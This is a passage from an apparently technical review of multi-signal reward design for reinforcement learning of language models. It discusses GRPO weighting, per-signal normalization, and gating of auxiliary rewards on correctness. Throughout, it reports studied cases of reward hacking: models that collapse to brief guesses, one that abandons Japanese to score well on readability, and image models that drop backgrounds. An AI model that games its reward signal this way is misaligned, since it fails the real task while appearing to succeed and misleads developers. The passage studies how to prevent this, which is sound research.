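But guessing was not the best way to earn the minimum. The gated policy's responses were both correct and short 33.2% of the time, so it would have scored higher on the minimum than the policy trained on it. For the 1.7B model, the figures were 16.4% with gating and 12.5% with the minimum. This suggests that the minimum failed because it gave no credit for solving a problem at length, which may be a necessary step towards solving it briefly. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

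### Changing the weights

In the negative-answer setting, lowering the weight on the easy signal delayed the 1.7B model's collapse but did not prevent it. Every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains much of this. If none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct, a lone negative answer gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the weight on its reward is 0.5 or 0.1. Because the division can cancel the weights, Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a suitable weighted sum can match other rules is less useful here. In the model, the weights matter again without the division, and the hard response wins if the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. With the division, even a ratio of 1 to 1,000 was too high for the hard response to win when ρ was 0.3, the signals were incompatible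 and the starting policy favored the easy response.

Another rule lowered the auxiliary weight during training whenever more than half the responses passed the auxiliary signal. Once they did, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, leaving correctness as the only reward. The 4B model still ended up writing nine-token guesses, with a pass@4 of 0.222. The gaming probably persisted because a policy that writes only guesses gives the algorithm no worked solutions to reinforce. This is a serious problem for the idea that gaming limits itself, since diminishing returns may arrive after the policy has stopped trying anything else.

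Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had some success with a gentler version in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. They multiply each signal's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the signal's average over the current batch of responses, from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight shrinks as $s$ rises. With $\gamma = 1$, a formatting signal averaging 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, and a correctness signal averaging 0.4 keeps 60%. The diminishing returns depend on the whole policy's performance, so the theorem about fixed rules does not apply.

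On mathematics problems, this improved correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons against fixed weights, each based on a single training run. The method does not guarantee that the policy will keep what it has learned. A signal that the policy cannot raise also keeps a large weight, because the formula treats any distance from the maximum as room for improvement.

### Normalizing each signal

GRPO can also favor a signal just because its scores vary more. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that for uncorrelated signals, the correlation between a signal and the advantage is the signal's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two such signals have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Their remedy is to normalize every signal within the group before adding them:

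$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{s_k},$$

where $r_{ik}$ is response i's score on signal k. Both correlations then become 0.71. Changing a signal's zero point or units no longer matters, which solves part of the problem of comparable scales.

They tested this on translation into Japanese, with one signal for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. With separate normalization it kept translating, and a language-model judge preferred its output to the starting model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% under ordinary GRPO.

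Normalization puts reward signals on the same scale but doesn't make them equally easy to earn. When Li and colleagues normalized rewards for correctness and brevity, which were already on the same scale, the 4B model's pass@4 was 0.217, compared with 0.021 for correctness and negative answers.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a milder version of the same problem with a similar method. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model reached an almost perfect length score in about 100 steps, while correctness dropped before recovering later. One possible reason for the recovery is that 4,000 tokens left enough room for a worked solution, which corresponds to a high η. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

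### Delaying gaming with another signal

Adding a signal can help for a while if it covers something the original signal leaves out. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained diffusion models to generate images. When the models were rewarded only for including the objects named in the prompt, they often simplified or omitted the backgrounds. Adding a reward model trained on human preferences made the scenes richer and delayed the gaming, but shortcuts could still take over with enough training, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

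A KL penalty mainly delayed gaming. Models trained with and without it showed similar gaming at similar reward levels. The evidence is a visual comparison of images, so it doesn't show how long the delay was.

### Putting one signal first

Gating takes a different approach from concave aggregation, because it gives one signal priority instead of balancing them. Li and colleagues call the priority signal the anchor. With one auxiliary signal, their reward is

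$$R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda},$$

where $R_P$ is the anchor, $R_A$ is the auxiliary signal, and λ here sets how much the auxiliary signal counts. With λ = 1, a correct but long answer earns 0.5, a correct and short one earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing however short it is. For pass/fail signals, this is the average of the correctness score and the minimum, so it restores the credit for long solutions that the minimum takes away.

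In the model, the hard response now leads by $(1-\eta)\rho/(1+\lambda)$. GRPO converges on it from any starting policy if η is below 1 and ρ is above zero. The choice of λ mattered little in practice. For values from 0.25 to 4, the 1.7B model's accuracy in the brevity setting stayed between 0.254 and 0.282. Averaging the rewards gave 0.119, and rewarding correctness alone gave 0.310.

Gating rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, so brevity can never make up for a wrong answer, though a correct answer can make up for excessive length. A concave rule that treats the signals alike cannot do this, because it gives a short, wrong answer the same reward as a long, correct one. Gating also doesn't need diminishing returns, because a wrong answer earns nothing for being short.

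Li and colleagues choose the anchor by training a separate copy of the starting model on each signal for 300 steps. They measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, in KL divergence per token, and pick the signal that moved its copy least. They reason that shortcuts tend to be outputs the starting model rarely produces, so learning them requires a large change. In the mathematics experiments, the auxiliary signals moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so correctness became the anchor in every setting.

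This test assumes that at least one signal has no such shortcut. It can also pick the wrong anchor if the starting model already takes a shortcut often. If a model begins most answers with a polite phrase, a signal that rewards the phrase will hardly change the model, so that signal could become the anchor. Developers who know which signal matters most can choose it as the anchor without the test. Neither approach helps if several signals deserve priority, as helpfulness and harmlessness might. A gate also doesn't stop a model from gaming the anchor itself, and a trick that gets a wrong answer past the correctness check would unlock the auxiliary credit too.

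Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reached similar advice after training a search agent on a weighted sum of five components. These were the overlap between its answer and the correct one, a reward for using the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, even though the training reward had risen to about 0.50. Verma concluded that changing the weights would only move the problem, and switched to

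$$F + F\,\sigma(F)\,(\text{other components}),$$

where $F$ is the overlap, from 0 to 1. The multiplier $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at $F = 0.5$ and 0.73 for a perfect one. It has increasing returns over this range, the opposite of a concave rule. Verma reports that the gate stopped the gaming, though the runs were small and some of the tests of individual components remained unfinished.

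When penalties are multiplied by a gate, a completely wrong answer incurs none of them. Verma's main warning is that if almost no answers are correct, the gate stays closed and the policy learns nothing from the auxiliary components. In that case, Verma recommends giving partial credit, or training on good examples or easier problems first.

Gating also helped in experiments by Liu and colleagues. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% on AIME mathematics competition problems before training, and 53.1% after training with separately normalized rewards for correctness and length. Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised the score to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

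Once every response in a group is correct, they all pass the gate and only the auxiliary signals distinguish them. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalizing each signal separately can then magnify tiny differences. If seven of eight correct responses tie on length and the eighth scores 0.01 lower, the eighth's total after normalization is −2.47, lower than the −1.87 a wrong answer gets in a group with four correct and four wrong.

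In a 4-billion-parameter model trained on four kinds of task, keeping the gated auxiliary signals lowered the mathematics score by 7.9 points compared with dropping them, but raised the writing score by 5.3 points. The proposed solution adjusts the auxiliary scores so that they never favor a response with a lower primary score. In the default version, they also never distinguish between responses with perfect primary scores. On average across the four kinds of task, this did better than either keeping the gated signals unchanged or dropping them.
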